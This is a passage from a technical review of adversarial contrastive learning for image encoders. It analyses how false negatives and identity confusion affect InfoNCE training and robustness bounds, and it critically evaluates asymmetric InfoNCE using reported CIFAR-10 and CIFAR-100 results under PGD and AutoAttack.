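The penalty can still lead training to a bad choice. In another example from Arora and colleagues, one encoder gives the mean classifier zero loss but places points of the same class far apart, so training again prefers the encoder that maps everything to zero. A richer set of encoders would also include one that separates the classes and keeps points of the same class close together.

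### A proof that uses every negative

The cost in the bound comes partly from the way the proof handles collisions. Zhang and colleagues avoid it in their theory of clean training by comparing InfoNCE with the cross-entropy loss of the mean classifier. For C equally common classes and an image of class y, the two losses are

$$\text{classifier: } -f(x)\cdot\mu_y+\log\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f(x)\cdot\mu_c}$$

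$$\text{contrastive: } -f(x)\cdot f(x^+)+\log\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)}$$

This version of InfoNCE averages over the negatives, leaves the positive out of the sum and has a temperature of 1. The classifier's sum runs over every class, including the correct one. For random negatives to estimate that sum, about one in C of them should come from the anchor's own class, where C is the number of classes. False negatives occur at this rate, so removing them would make the estimate worse.

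Their Theorem 3 assumes that features have length 1 and that positives are drawn independently from the anchor's class. Under these assumptions, the classifier's loss exceeds the contrastive loss by at most e/√k, where k is the number of negatives. This limit is 0.27 for 100 negatives and 0.085 for 1,022. The bound in Zou and Liu's Theorem 16, by contrast, multiplies the contrastive risk by 37,600 for ten classes and 100 negatives. In the other direction, the contrastive loss exceeds the classifier's loss by at most e/√k plus half the within-class variance of the features.

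Zhang and colleagues note that this agrees with practice, because contrastive encoders can rival supervised ones even when false negatives aren't removed. They add that their result doesn't rule out gains from choosing negatives more carefully.

Their theorem has no attacker, but the upper bound survives one:

1. For each image, take the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the mean classifier. It depends on the image and its class, but not on which positive and negatives the tuple contains.
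2. The attacker in training could choose the same δ, so the attacked contrastive loss is at least the ordinary contrastive loss at x + δ.
3. The clean argument applies at x + δ. The attacked feature still has length 1, and the error of e/√k holds for every feature vector of that length.

The mean classifier's cross-entropy under attack is therefore at most the adversarial contrastive risk plus e/√k, where k is the number of negatives. Under the latent-class model, false negatives need not loosen the guarantee much if there are enough negatives, but the bound also depends on the temperature t. At t = 0.5, a similar calculation bounds the error by about 41/k, or 0.04 for 1,022 negatives. At t = 0.1, the bound with the same number of negatives is about 475,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

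The lower bound weakens more under attack because the attacker sees the particular positive. Many negatives average out, but there is only one positive, and a perturbation can exploit how it differs from the class average.

When the positive pair is two views of one photograph, false negatives affect the upper bound again. Replacing f(x⁺) with the class average μ_y then adds an error of up to the average distance between them, as it did for the hinge loss. Treating images of the same class as negatives pushes them apart, which increases this distance.

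Overlapping views counteract the repulsion between false negatives. With perfectly matched views and enough overlap, all the images of a class would share one feature vector, and repulsion could not separate them. Actual encoders match views only approximately, so the outcome depends on the balance between matching and repulsion. An attack might even link more images, where the ε-balls around their views overlap, but it could link images of different classes as well as images of the same class.

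### Classmates pushed apart

The gradient of InfoNCE, which Kalantidis and colleagues write out, shows how the repulsion works. Let z be the anchor's feature vector, z⁺ the positive's and z_i those of the negatives. Let p⁺ and p_i be their shares of the exponentiated similarities, which add up to 1. Lowering the loss moves z in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z}=\frac1t\Big[(1-p^+)z^+-\sum_i p_i z_i\Big]=\frac1t\sum_i p_i\,(z^+-z_i)$$

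Each negative adds a pull on the anchor's representation towards the positive and an equally weighted push away from the negative. In the latent-class model, the positive is a random sample from the anchor's class, so the pull offsets the push from a false negative, which belongs to the same class. If the positive is instead another view of the same image and its representation already matches the anchor's, the pull only lengthens the anchor's representation. Normalisation cancels that change, leaving only the push away from the false negative.

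For example, suppose that the temperature t is 0.5 and that an anchor has similarity 1 with its positive, 0.8 with a false negative (an image of its own class) and 0 with an image of another class. Their softmax weights are 55%, 37% and 7%. Because feature vectors have fixed length, only the part of each push perpendicular to the anchor changes the anchor's features. That part is 60% of the push from the false negative and all of the push from the other image. The false negative therefore still moves the anchor about three times as strongly as the image that the encoder should separate from it.

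According to *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020), false negatives in ordinary training cause the encoder to discard information about meaning and training to converge more slowly. *SCCL-DT* (2026) describes how they also push apart chest X-rays with compatible meanings.

Finer separation can make an encoder more sensitive to small changes in its input. If two photographs are a distance r apart in pixels and their features are a distance s apart, then the features must change at a rate of at least s/r somewhere on the line between the photographs. Pushing the features apart raises this minimum rate, because r stays the same. The encoder may also need faint details, such as the texture of a dog's fur, to tell one dog from another, and an attacker can alter such details with small changes to the pixels.

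Spread also brings images closer to class boundaries. If ten classes are arranged around a circle with their centres 36 degrees apart, images in tight clusters are about 18 degrees from the nearest boundary. When each class instead fills its arc evenly, the average distance falls to 9 degrees and some images lie right at a boundary.

But high-dimensional features can separate photographs of the same class without making the classifier less robust. Suppose one group of coordinates identifies the class and another identifies the individual photograph. A linear classifier can ignore the second group. If that group takes up half of the feature vector's squared length, the class coordinates shrink to 71% of their original size, but the effect of a perturbation on them shrinks by the same factor, so the same attacks succeed. Separating photographs of the same class does harm only if encoding individual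 details leaves the network less capacity to encode the class, or if the classifier relies on those details.

Clean training provides some evidence of competition between features. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, changed the loss so that the encoder kept more information about properties such as brightness and hue. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting such properties rose from 57.7% to 80.5% (chance is 50%), while class accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, class accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. The experiment did not vary false negatives or measure robustness, and Rusak and colleagues attribute the trade-off mainly to how augmentations create the views.

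Adversarial training should limit the harm from false negatives. If an encoder separates two examples of the same class by a detail that small perturbations can change, the attack can easily raise the contrastive loss, and the next update penalises reliance on that detail. The loss still pushes the encoder to separate the two examples, but the encoder has to use differences that survive the attack.

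### Attacks that stay inside the class

The 2022 survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* describes the attack used in training as a search for the most dissimilar positive, with all the different images in a batch serving as each other's negatives. This procedure treats images of the same class as negatives, just as it does images of different classes.

The table uses a tuple with one image from the anchor's class and one from another class among the negatives, t = 0.5, and two perturbations available to the attacker. Its last two columns give the InfoNCE loss with and without the same-class image among the negatives.

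| | Similarity to positive | Similarity to classmate | Similarity to other class | Loss with classmate | Loss without classmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Perturbation A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When the negatives include a false negative, which is another image of the same class, the attack moves the image towards that false negative and no closer to the other class. Without the false negative, the attack picks a different perturbation, which might push the image across a class boundary.

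This problem gets worse with more negatives. With one negative per anchor, a tuple contains either an image of the anchor's class or an image of another class, so the two can't both influence the attack. With 1,000 negatives and ten classes, almost every tuple contains both. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, so the negatives that contribute most to that gradient have the most influence on the attack's direction. Kalantidis and colleagues found that, in training without attacks, images of the anchor's class make up more and more of the hardest negatives as the encoder improves. If the same happens under adversarial training, attacks will increasingly move the anchor within its own class instead of toward another.

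In the latent-class model, the positive is a random member of the anchor's class, so an attacker who moves the anchor towards its class also moves it towards the positive and gains little. When the positive is a view of the same photograph, moving the anchor away from that photograph and towards the rest of its class can raise the loss substantially. The misdirection of the attack therefore has the same cause as the repulsion.

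The theorem still holds when the attack preserves the class, because the worst contrastive loss bounds the loss under every other perturbation. In the table, A's loss of 0.93 is an upper limit on B's. But training reduces the loss under A directly and the loss under B only as a side effect. Training targets B only once A's loss falls below B's, which may never happen if the classmate stays similar to the anchor. The side effect could still be useful, since an encoder that responds less to A may respond less to perturbations in general.

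The closest evidence on how often attacks stay inside a class is indirect. The small drop in accuracy that Ho and Vasconcelos found, and the lack of further damage when Kim and colleagues doubled the size limit, are both consistent with many attacks ending near another image of the same class. But neither result shows where the attacked images went. A direct test would record how often the negative whose similarity to the attacked image increased most has the same label as that image, and compare that rate with τ.

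*Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for only raising the loss between positives. Its method, SwARo, is inspired by targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class. A target helps with false negatives only to the extent that it lies in a different class from the image.

### Evidence from ordinary contrastive training

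*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct attempt to link false negatives to robustness. It argues that false negatives make all images repel each other, so the features spread evenly over the sphere. According to the paper, this even spread leaves classes poorly separated, which makes small perturbations more effective.

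They support the second step with a calculation that treats areas on the sphere as if they were distances, so it is only a heuristic. They also measured the separation on CIFAR-10. The average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the average distance between images of the same class for SimCLR, and 1.98 times for supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to attract all images of the same class and repel only images of other classes. This ratio is a crude measure of how well a classifier can separate the classes, since the SimCLR encoder supported 92.7% clean accuracy with a ratio of only 1.19.

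For the main comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, without adversarial training, and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three rows show SimCLR combined with different methods for finding and removing false negatives. FNC comes from the 2020 paper on false negative cancellation, IFND finds false negatives by clustering, and Adaptive FNC is their own method.

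| Method | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| SimCLR | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| SimCLR with FNC | 94.9 | 28.6 | 14.7 | 6.6 |
| SimCLR with IFND | 95.1 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| SimCLR with Adaptive FNC | 93.5 | 33.6 | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of false negatives, because the supervised method both stops pushing apart examples of the same class and starts pulling them together. Either change could make the classes tighter. On CIFAR-100, where a random negative is a tenth as likely to be false, the difference under AutoAttack at 1/255 was smaller (11.9% against 8.7%). This fits the false-negative explanation, but the supervised contrastive encoder was less robust there than a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which reached 13.6%.

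The comparison of published ImageNet models is even less controlled, because the models differ in more than their negatives. Under AutoAttack at a quarter of a brightness step, a supervised ResNet-50 kept 16.2% accuracy, SimCLR 4.4%, and BYOL, which uses no negatives, 17.3%. SwAV, which has no contrastive negatives either, kept only 10.8%, and it did worse than SimCLR under FGSM at one brightness step. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to SwAV's clustering rule, which forces images to spread evenly over the clusters. Their explanation supports even spreading as a cause of fragility, but SwAV's result also shows that an encoder can be fragile without false negatives. DINO, which also uses no negatives, was tested on a different architecture. It was more accurate than the supervised network under AutoAttack (51.5% to 47.0%) but less accurate under PGD at one brightness step (14.1% to 27.5%).

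Removing false negatives from SimCLR comes closer to a causal test, since it changes only how the loss treats similar images. Adaptive FNC drops every negative whose similarity to the anchor exceeds a threshold. In the best version, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.7 during training, as the similarities become more reliable. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose by 5.6 points, while clean accuracy rose by less than one point. The other two methods improved clean accuracy more and robustness less, so a better encoder alone doesn't explain the robustness gain.

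Even so, a similarity threshold can't distinguish an image of the anchor's class from a genuine negative that resembles the anchor. Adaptive FNC may therefore help partly by removing hard negatives of every class. The description of the method is also ambiguous. According to the text around its formula, the method adds the removed images to the positives, but according to a later passage, it avoids pulling them toward the anchor. Repeating Kalantidis and colleagues' label-based experiment and measuring robustness as well as clean accuracy would remove both doubts.

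These are also comparisons between fragile encoders. At the usual limit of 8/255, AutoAttack reduced both the supervised and the self-supervised network to 0.0%.

### Evidence under adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues also added Adaptive FNC to RoCL and ACL, the two founding methods designed for robustness. The table again gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
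|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 86.0 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 11.2 |
| RoCL with Adaptive FNC | 87.9 | 45.9 | 43.1 | 12.1 |
| ACL | 86.2 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 10.2 |
| ACL with Adaptive FNC | 87.9 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 10.8 |

Every figure improves, though the reported average gain of about 5% is relative to the starting accuracy. In absolute terms, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rises by 2.3 points for RoCL and 1.5 for ACL. Clean accuracy rises by similar amounts, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the drop caused by the attack hardly changes. It goes from 45.2 to 44.8 points for RoCL and from 46.4 to 46.6 for ACL. In ordinary training, removing false negatives helped mainly under attack, but here it seems to improve the encoder in general, with little extra protection.

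One would expect this if adversarial training already penalises the fragile details that separate classmates. The result also gives little sign that misdirected attacks were greatly reducing these methods' robustness, unless the threshold missed most of the classmates that attracted the attacks. The absolute figures need some caution, because Luo and colleagues measured only 26.12% for RoCL with a linear probe under AutoAttack at the same limit. The two papers probably used different networks or trained the classifier differently.

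## What does asymmetric InfoNCE change, and does it work?

Yu and colleagues proposed asymmetric InfoNCE, a modified contrastive loss, to counter identity confusion. It changes how far a clean image's features move towards those of its attacked copy, and it gives extra weight to negatives that resemble the anchor. On CIFAR-10 it makes linear probes 1.7 to 4 points more robust under a fairly weak attack, but most of that gain disappears under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues offer a mechanism and experiments but no theorem.

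### Positives that look like negatives

A cropped or recoloured photograph is usually closer to its original than to other photographs. An attack is designed to produce a copy that is closer to a different photograph. This causes the identity confusion described earlier, in which the loss pulls the clean image towards that copy while pushing it away from the photograph the copy resembles.

Identity confusion is different from the problem of false negatives, which come from sampling and exist without any attack. The attack causes identity confusion, and this can happen even with a genuine negative, so removing every false negative wouldn't prevent it. When the two coincide, the confusion may be harmless. If a dog's attacked copy lands next to another dog, pulling the first dog towards that copy doesn't hurt a classifier that only has to recognise dogs.

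With a single negative, the InfoNCE gradient given earlier makes the conflict exact. If the attacked copy has features z^a, and the negative has features z⁻ and share p⁻, the clean anchor z moves in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z}=\frac{p^-}{t}\,(z^a-z^-)$$

If the attack has made the copy and the negative alike, the difference is zero and the anchor doesn't move at all. The attacked copy, however, still moves towards the anchor:

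$$-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z^a}=\frac{p^-}{t}\,z$$

In this example, the features lie on a circle, with the anchor at 0° and the negative at 60°, and the attack rotates the copy from 20° to 80°. The table uses t = 0.5 and includes only movement along the circle, because the features have fixed length.

| Angle of attacked copy | Loss | Anchor's update | Attacked copy's update |
|---|---|---|---|
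| 20° | 0.35 | 0.31 away from the negative | 0.20 towards the anchor |
| 40° | 0.46 | 0.17 away from the negative | 0.48 towards the anchor |
| 60° | 0.69 | 0 | 0.87 towards the anchor |
| 80° | 1.07 | 0.16 towards the negative | 1.30 towards the anchor |

As the attack gets stronger, the anchor's update becomes useless and then harmful, while the attacked copy's update keeps growing. Identity confusion therefore damages only part of the training signal. The model learns robustness from the other part, which brings the attacked copy back.

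With more negatives, the anchor can move the wrong way even before the attack overshoots. Suppose there are ten negatives. One has the same features as the attacked copy, with similarity 0.5 to the anchor, and the other nine have similarity 0. The attacked copy pulls the anchor with weight 1.62, while the negative with the same features pushes it away with weight only 0.38. The other nine negatives also push the anchor away from themselves, so it moves towards the wrong photograph.

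It also matters which image is the anchor. In RoCL's second term, the anchor is the attacked copy, so the loss pulls the clean image towards the attacked copy with no balancing push from the negatives.

None of this contradicts Theorem 8 of Zou and Liu. Identity confusion is about whether gradient steps reach an encoder with low adversarial contrastive risk, which the theorem doesn't address.

### Inferior positives

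Yu and colleagues start from a general loss with adjustable weights:

$$\ell_{\text{asym}}=-\log\frac{\lambda^+e^{s_\alpha(x,x^+)/t}}{\lambda^+e^{s_\alpha(x,x^+)/t}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,e^{s_\alpha(x,x_i^-)/t}}$$

Setting every λ to 1 and using the ordinary similarity gives InfoNCE back. Their first version, called inferior positives, keeps the weights at 1 and changes the similarity. For a clean image and its attacked copy,

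$$s_\alpha(z,z^a)=\alpha\,s\big(z,\mathrm{sg}(z^a)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,s\big(\mathrm{sg}(z),z^a\big)$$

where sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat a vector as a constant when it computes the update. The α part moves only the clean image and the 1−α part moves only the attacked copy. At α = 0 the clean image stays put and the copy does all the moving. At α = 0.5 both get half their usual update, which is the symmetric case.

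Both halves of the formula have the same value, so s_α equals the ordinary similarity for any α. Inferior positives therefore leave the value of the loss unchanged and change only the direction in which training moves the encoder. A given encoder has the same adversarial contrastive risk as before, and any bound computed from that risk is also the same, so any benefit must come from training reaching a better encoder.

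The change is also a little different from the verbal description of a weaker pull. As the formula is written, s_α applies to the negatives as well, so α scales the anchor's whole update, including the push away from other images. Within this term the anchor moves less, but in the same direction. What changes its overall direction is the other term in the loss:

$$L_{\text{IP}}=\ell_{\text{asym}}(\text{clean},\text{clean};\,0.5)+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{asym}}(\text{clean},\text{attacked};\,\alpha)$$

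The number γ sets the balance between the two terms. With a small α, the clean pair has more influence on where the clean image goes. In the last row of the table above, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the anchor's movement towards the negative from 0.08 to 0.03 and raises the attacked copy's return from 0.65 to 1.04.

Yu and colleagues expect confusion to fade as the encoder becomes robust, so they also let α rise during training. They measure the distance d between the features of an image and its attacked copy and set

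$$\alpha=\alpha_{\min}+(d_{\max}-d)\,\frac{0.5-\alpha_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

Here d_max is the average distance over the warm-up epochs, during which α stays fixed, while d_min and α_min are settings to tune. For example, with α_min = 0.2, d_max = 1 and d_min = 0.4, a distance of 0.7 gives α = 0.35. When the distance falls to 0.4, α reaches 0.5 and the attacked copy counts as an ordinary augmentation.

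### Hard negatives

The other version changes the weights of the negatives, which include the attacked copies of other images in the batch. If the attacked copy of image A resembles image B, the loss should push the two apart more strongly than it does unrelated images. So each negative gets the weight e^(s/t), where s is its similarity to the anchor.

In InfoNCE, more similar negatives already contribute more to the sum. The weight squares each negative's contribution, from e^(s/t) to e^(2s/t), which is the same as halving the temperature for the negatives. For example, if t = 0.5 and one negative has similarity 0.6 while nine have 0, the similar negative's share of the negatives' total rises from 27% to 55%.

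The idea comes from *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* by Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020). They sample negatives with probability proportional to e^(βs), up to a scaling by the temperature, so β sets how strongly the sample favours hard negatives. In practice, they reweight an ordinary batch and divide the weights by their average, a step missing from Yu and colleagues' formula.

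Robinson and colleagues prove that, as β grows, their objective approaches one in which every negative is the hardest possible image from another class. With infinitely many negatives, any encoder that minimises this worst-case objective maps each class to a single point and spaces the points so that each is, on average, as far as possible from its nearest neighbour, which is good for classification. But the proof assumes that no negative shares the anchor's class and that positives can be any images of that class. It also doesn't consider attacks, so an encoder could place all clean images perfectly and still map an attacked one somewhere else. Rusak and colleagues also have a result for hard negatives, on recovering the hidden factors that generated the data, but it doesn't cover attacks either.

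Favouring similar negatives is a problem because many of them belong to the anchor's class. Robinson and colleagues describe a trade-off in which harder negatives give a better learning signal but make every uncorrected false negative more harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 negatives at t = 0.5, with 100 false ones at similarity 0.5, the weights raise the false negatives' share of the total from 23% to 45%. Yu and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a correction known as debiasing.

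### Debiasing without labels

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, took the correction from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains classifiers from positive examples and a mixture of unlabelled ones. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of same-class and different-class images, and τ is again the collision probability, the distribution of all images is

$$p=\tau p^++(1-\tau)p^-,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^-=\frac{p-\tau p^+}{1-\tau}$$

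Random negatives are samples from p, and positives stand in for samples from p⁺. It is then possible to estimate what genuine negatives would contribute to the loss without knowing which ones are genuine. Write E_j for the exponentiated similarity of positive j and E_i for that of negative i, with weight w_i. For M positives and k negatives, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_iE_i-\frac{k}{M}\,\tau\sum_{j=1}^{M}E_j\Big)$$

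Chuang and colleagues bound the error in the unweighted version of the loss. At a temperature of 1, with τ = 0.1, 510 negatives and one positive, the bound is 0.28 from the negatives plus 0.62 from the positive. Most of the bound comes from the single positive, and they found that adding a second helped noticeably on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In ordinary training, debiasing with one positive raised SimCLR's clean accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26 points.

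The bound assumes the latent-class model, but another view of the same photograph is usually more similar to the anchor than a random image of the same class is, so the estimate subtracts too much. In the example with 1,000 negatives, the 100 false ones contribute 272 to the unweighted sum. If the positive is a clean view at similarity 0.9, debiasing removes 605, more than twice the correct amount. With similarity weights, the false negatives contribute 739, so removing 605 is closer to correct. If the positive is an attacked copy at similarity 0.5, the method removes only 272 of the 739. The correction can therefore remove too much or too little, depending on how successful the attack was.

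### When the positive's coefficient turns negative

The denominator of the contrastive loss adds the positive's own term E to the estimate above. The estimate also contains −kτE/(M(1−τ)). Collecting the two gives the positive the coefficient

$$1-\frac{k\tau}{M(1-\tau)}=\frac{M-(M+k)\tau}{M-M\tau}$$

which is the λ⁺ that Yu and colleagues use. (With several positives, the others should also stay in the denominator with negative coefficients, but their final formula leaves them out.)

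This coefficient is negative whenever τ is larger than M/(M+k), which is normally the case on CIFAR-10. With τ = 0.1, 510 negatives and one positive, the coefficient is about −55.7, and it takes 57 positives to raise it above zero. With 1,000 equally common classes, τ is only 0.001, and the same batch gives a coefficient of +0.49.

Subtracting the expected false negatives gives a negative coefficient in the denominator, so the negative sign is not in itself an error. It strengthens the pull towards the positive to offset the push from false negatives. If all 510 negatives have similarity 0 and t is 0.5, the factor on the pull rises from 0.99 to 1.36 for an attacked copy at similarity 0.5, and to 2.46 for a clean view at 0.9. This works against treating attacked copies as inferior positives, because a confused copy now attracts its clean image more strongly and a low α has to undo that.

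The general loss of Yu and colleagues has λ⁺ in both the numerator and the denominator, although debiasing calls for a change only in the denominator. If λ⁺ is positive, the extra factor is a constant and doesn't affect training, but if λ⁺ is −55.7 and the denominator is positive, the fraction is negative and has no real logarithm. The loss as written therefore can't be trained at ordinary CIFAR-10 settings, so working code presumably leaves λ⁺ out of the numerator.

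The estimate for the negatives can also fall below zero. Chuang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the average contribution of a negative at or above e^(−1/t), the smallest value an exponentiated similarity can have. Chuang (2020) marks this floor as optional in the code released with the paper. It should rarely matter at the code's default settings, τ = 0.1 and t = 0.5. Even a perfectly matched positive has an exponential of only 7.4, so the estimate is negative only if the negatives' exponentials average less than 0.74, and they average 1 when all the similarities are zero. Below a temperature of about 0.43, though, a perfectly matched positive makes the estimate negative even when the negatives' similarities are all zero. The floor then replaces the whole negative term with a constant, so the negatives no longer push on the anchor.

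Yu and colleagues don't mention a floor with their formulas or in the appendix. The notes to their released code, *A InfoNCE main*, list the hard-negative method's code as one of their sources, so the released code may include a floor taken from there. Anyone who reimplements the loss from the paper alone should add one.

### Results under PGD

Yu and colleagues put the new losses into two existing methods, RoCL and AdvCL. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* introduced AdvCL, which adds pseudo-labels to the label-free stage. All encoders were ResNet-18s, and the main attack was PGD with 20 steps. They trained AdvCL for 400 epochs instead of the original 1,000 because the longer run overfitted severely. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with IP for inferior positives and HN for hard negatives.

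| Training | Clean, linear probe | PGD, linear probe | PGD, adversarially trained linear layer | PGD, full adversarial finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84 | 38.98 | 47.82 | 50.54 |
| RoCL with IP | 87.63 | 41.46 | 50.08 | 50.29 |
| RoCL with HN | 84.14 | 40.00 | 48.31 | 51.73 |
| RoCL with both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 50.90 | 52.95 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 52.38 | 53.35 |
| AdvCL with IP | 82.37 | 52.33 | 53.22 | 53.56 |
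| AdvCL with HN | 81.34 | 52.61 | 53.20 | 54.07 |
| AdvCL with both | 83.15 | 52.65 | 53.19 | 53.74 |

Under the linear probe, the combined loss adds 4.0 points to RoCL and 1.65 to AdvCL. After full finetuning, it adds 2.4 to RoCL and 0.4 to AdvCL. RoCL, the weaker method, benefits more, perhaps because AdvCL's extra training signals already address part of the same problem.

For AdvCL, clean accuracy under the linear probe rises by 1.8 points, slightly more than robust accuracy, so the gap between the two does not shrink. For RoCL, the combined loss narrows this gap from 44.9 points to 42.7. Inferior positives alone widen it to 46.2, since they help clean images more than attacked ones. This is reasonable for a method that protects clean images from bad positives, but it means that part of the improvement comes from a generally better encoder.

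Results on CIFAR-100 are similar. The combined loss raises the linear probe's robust accuracy from 18.49% to 22.54% for RoCL and from 27.99% to 29.12% for AdvCL. Yu and colleagues also trained AdvCL encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fitted and tested classifiers on STL-10. Robust accuracy rose in 15 of 18 comparisons, by at most 1.5 percentage points. Two of the three falls occurred with the combined loss.

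The tables give single figures, with no repeated runs or error bars. Some figures are also inconsistent, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak evidence. The robust accuracy of AdvCL with hard negatives is 52.61% in the main table and 52.96% in a later one, and a figure for α-annealing is 51.27% in the text and 51.37% in a table. The 0.35-point difference between the two AdvCL figures is almost as large as the combined loss's gain on AdvCL after full finetuning.

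### Which part does the work?

To test the components separately, Yu and colleagues built a simple method, CoreACL, which uses two clean views and one attacked copy of each image. They first varied α in runs of 200 epochs. Values below 0.5 gave better clean and robust accuracy than the symmetric loss, but performance began to drop when α fell below 0.2. At α = 1, where only the clean image's representation moves, the encoder collapsed, mapping every image to the same point.

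Yu and colleagues take the collapse as confirmation that confused copies drag clean images towards other images. The collapse fits that explanation, but α controls two things. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 doubles the clean image's movement and also removes the attacked copy's movement, so nothing in the adversarial term trains the encoder to bring attacked images back. Either change could cause the collapse. Similarly, the improvement below 0.5 might come mostly from pulling the attacked copy back more strongly rather than from protecting the clean image. Varying the two strengths independently would separate these effects.

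Longer runs of 400 epochs gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreACL | 78.90 | 50.27 | 96 |
| with fixed α | 81.29 | 50.24 | 96 |
| with α-annealing | 79.46 | 51.37 | 101 |
| with annealed IP and HN | 81.19 | 51.31 | 101 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 182 |

In the longer runs, a fixed α improves only clean accuracy, and the robustness gain seen in the shorter runs disappears. Annealing α adds about a point of robustness, and hard negatives add no further robustness. The most practical finding may be that the modified plain method matches AdvCL in a little over half the time.

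For hard negatives, the ablation on AdvCL separates the similarity weights from the debiasing. The robust figures are again for PGD.

| AdvCL with | Clean, linear probe | Robust, linear probe | Robust, full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and debiasing | 81.34 | 52.96 | 54.07 |
| Weights only | 81.52 | 51.61 | 54.01 |
| Debiasing only | 76.93 | 50.01 | 52.60 |

Removing the debiasing lowers robustness by 1.35 points under the linear probe but by almost nothing after full finetuning. Clean accuracy rises slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that, without debiasing, the loss pushes apart adversarial images that belong together.

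More surprisingly, the last row shows that debiasing alone does worse than unmodified AdvCL, by 4.4 points on clean images and one point under attack, although it helped Chuang and colleagues in ordinary training. Subtracting too much could be part of the reason, because in the earlier arithmetic the unweighted correction overshot by a factor of two and the weights brought it closer to the right size. It can't be the whole reason, because Chuang and colleagues would have had the same overshoot. The experiment doesn't support the idea that correcting for false negatives is useful by itself in adversarial training.

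Yu and colleagues never measure identity confusion directly. They show that their losses increase the distances between negative pairs, and they interpret this as less confusion. However, those pairs include false negatives, which should be close together for classification, and the distances are not specific to attacked copies. A better measure would be how often an attacked copy is closer to another image than to its own original, with a separate count for images of other classes. That count should fall if the losses work as intended.

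### AutoAttack and later comparisons

PGD with 20 steps is a poor measure of gains this small. *ProFeAT* (2024) calls it a significantly weaker attack and recommends comparing defences only under AutoAttack or GAMA, a faster attack that gives similar estimates. For example, Yu and colleagues report that RoCL's linear probe keeps 38.98% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 32.47% under a longer PGD attack with restarts, and 24.11% under AutoAttack.

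Their appendix has AutoAttack results for AdvCL, in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-10, full finetuning | CIFAR-100, linear probe | CIFAR-100, full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 43.48 | 49.58 | 19.57 | 24.46 |
| with IP | 43.57 | 49.90 | 19.80 | 24.73 |
| with HN | 43.68 | 49.93 | 21.23 | 25.22 |
| with both | 42.92 | 50.28 | 21.43 | 25.06 |

On CIFAR-10, the linear-probe gain of 1.65 points under PGD becomes a loss of 0.56. This weakens the case for the method considerably, because the linear probe is the most informative test of label-free training. Full finetuning keeps a gain of 0.7 points. CIFAR-100 results are better, with gains of 1.9 and 0.6 points, and nearly all of the 1.9-point gain comes from hard negatives.

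RoCL also loses some of its improvement under AutoAttack. With an adversarially trained linear layer on CIFAR-10, the combined loss raised accuracy by 3.1 points under 20-step PGD, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.81% to 30.37%. With full finetuning, accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 46.69% to 47.05%. Gains under PGD that vanish under AutoAttack can mean that a defence has made gradients less useful to the attacker without making the classifier harder to fool. Stronger similarity weights might have that effect, but nobody has tested this.

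*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), by another group, reports similar results. Adding asymmetric InfoNCE to AdvCL on a ResNet-18 raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.24% to 83.78%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 41.08% to 41.32%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 16.83% to 17.23%. These accuracies are well below those of Yu and colleagues after full finetuning, so the set-ups probably differ, but in this comparison the loss mainly improves accuracy on clean images.

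Later work has tended to keep the hard-negative part of the idea. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, describe asymmetric InfoNCE as AdvCL improved by hard negative sampling and list it among the losses that their regulariser can extend. They considered a different method, which adjusts augmentation strength during training, the best available at the time.

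## Which other corrections follow from the same diagnoses?

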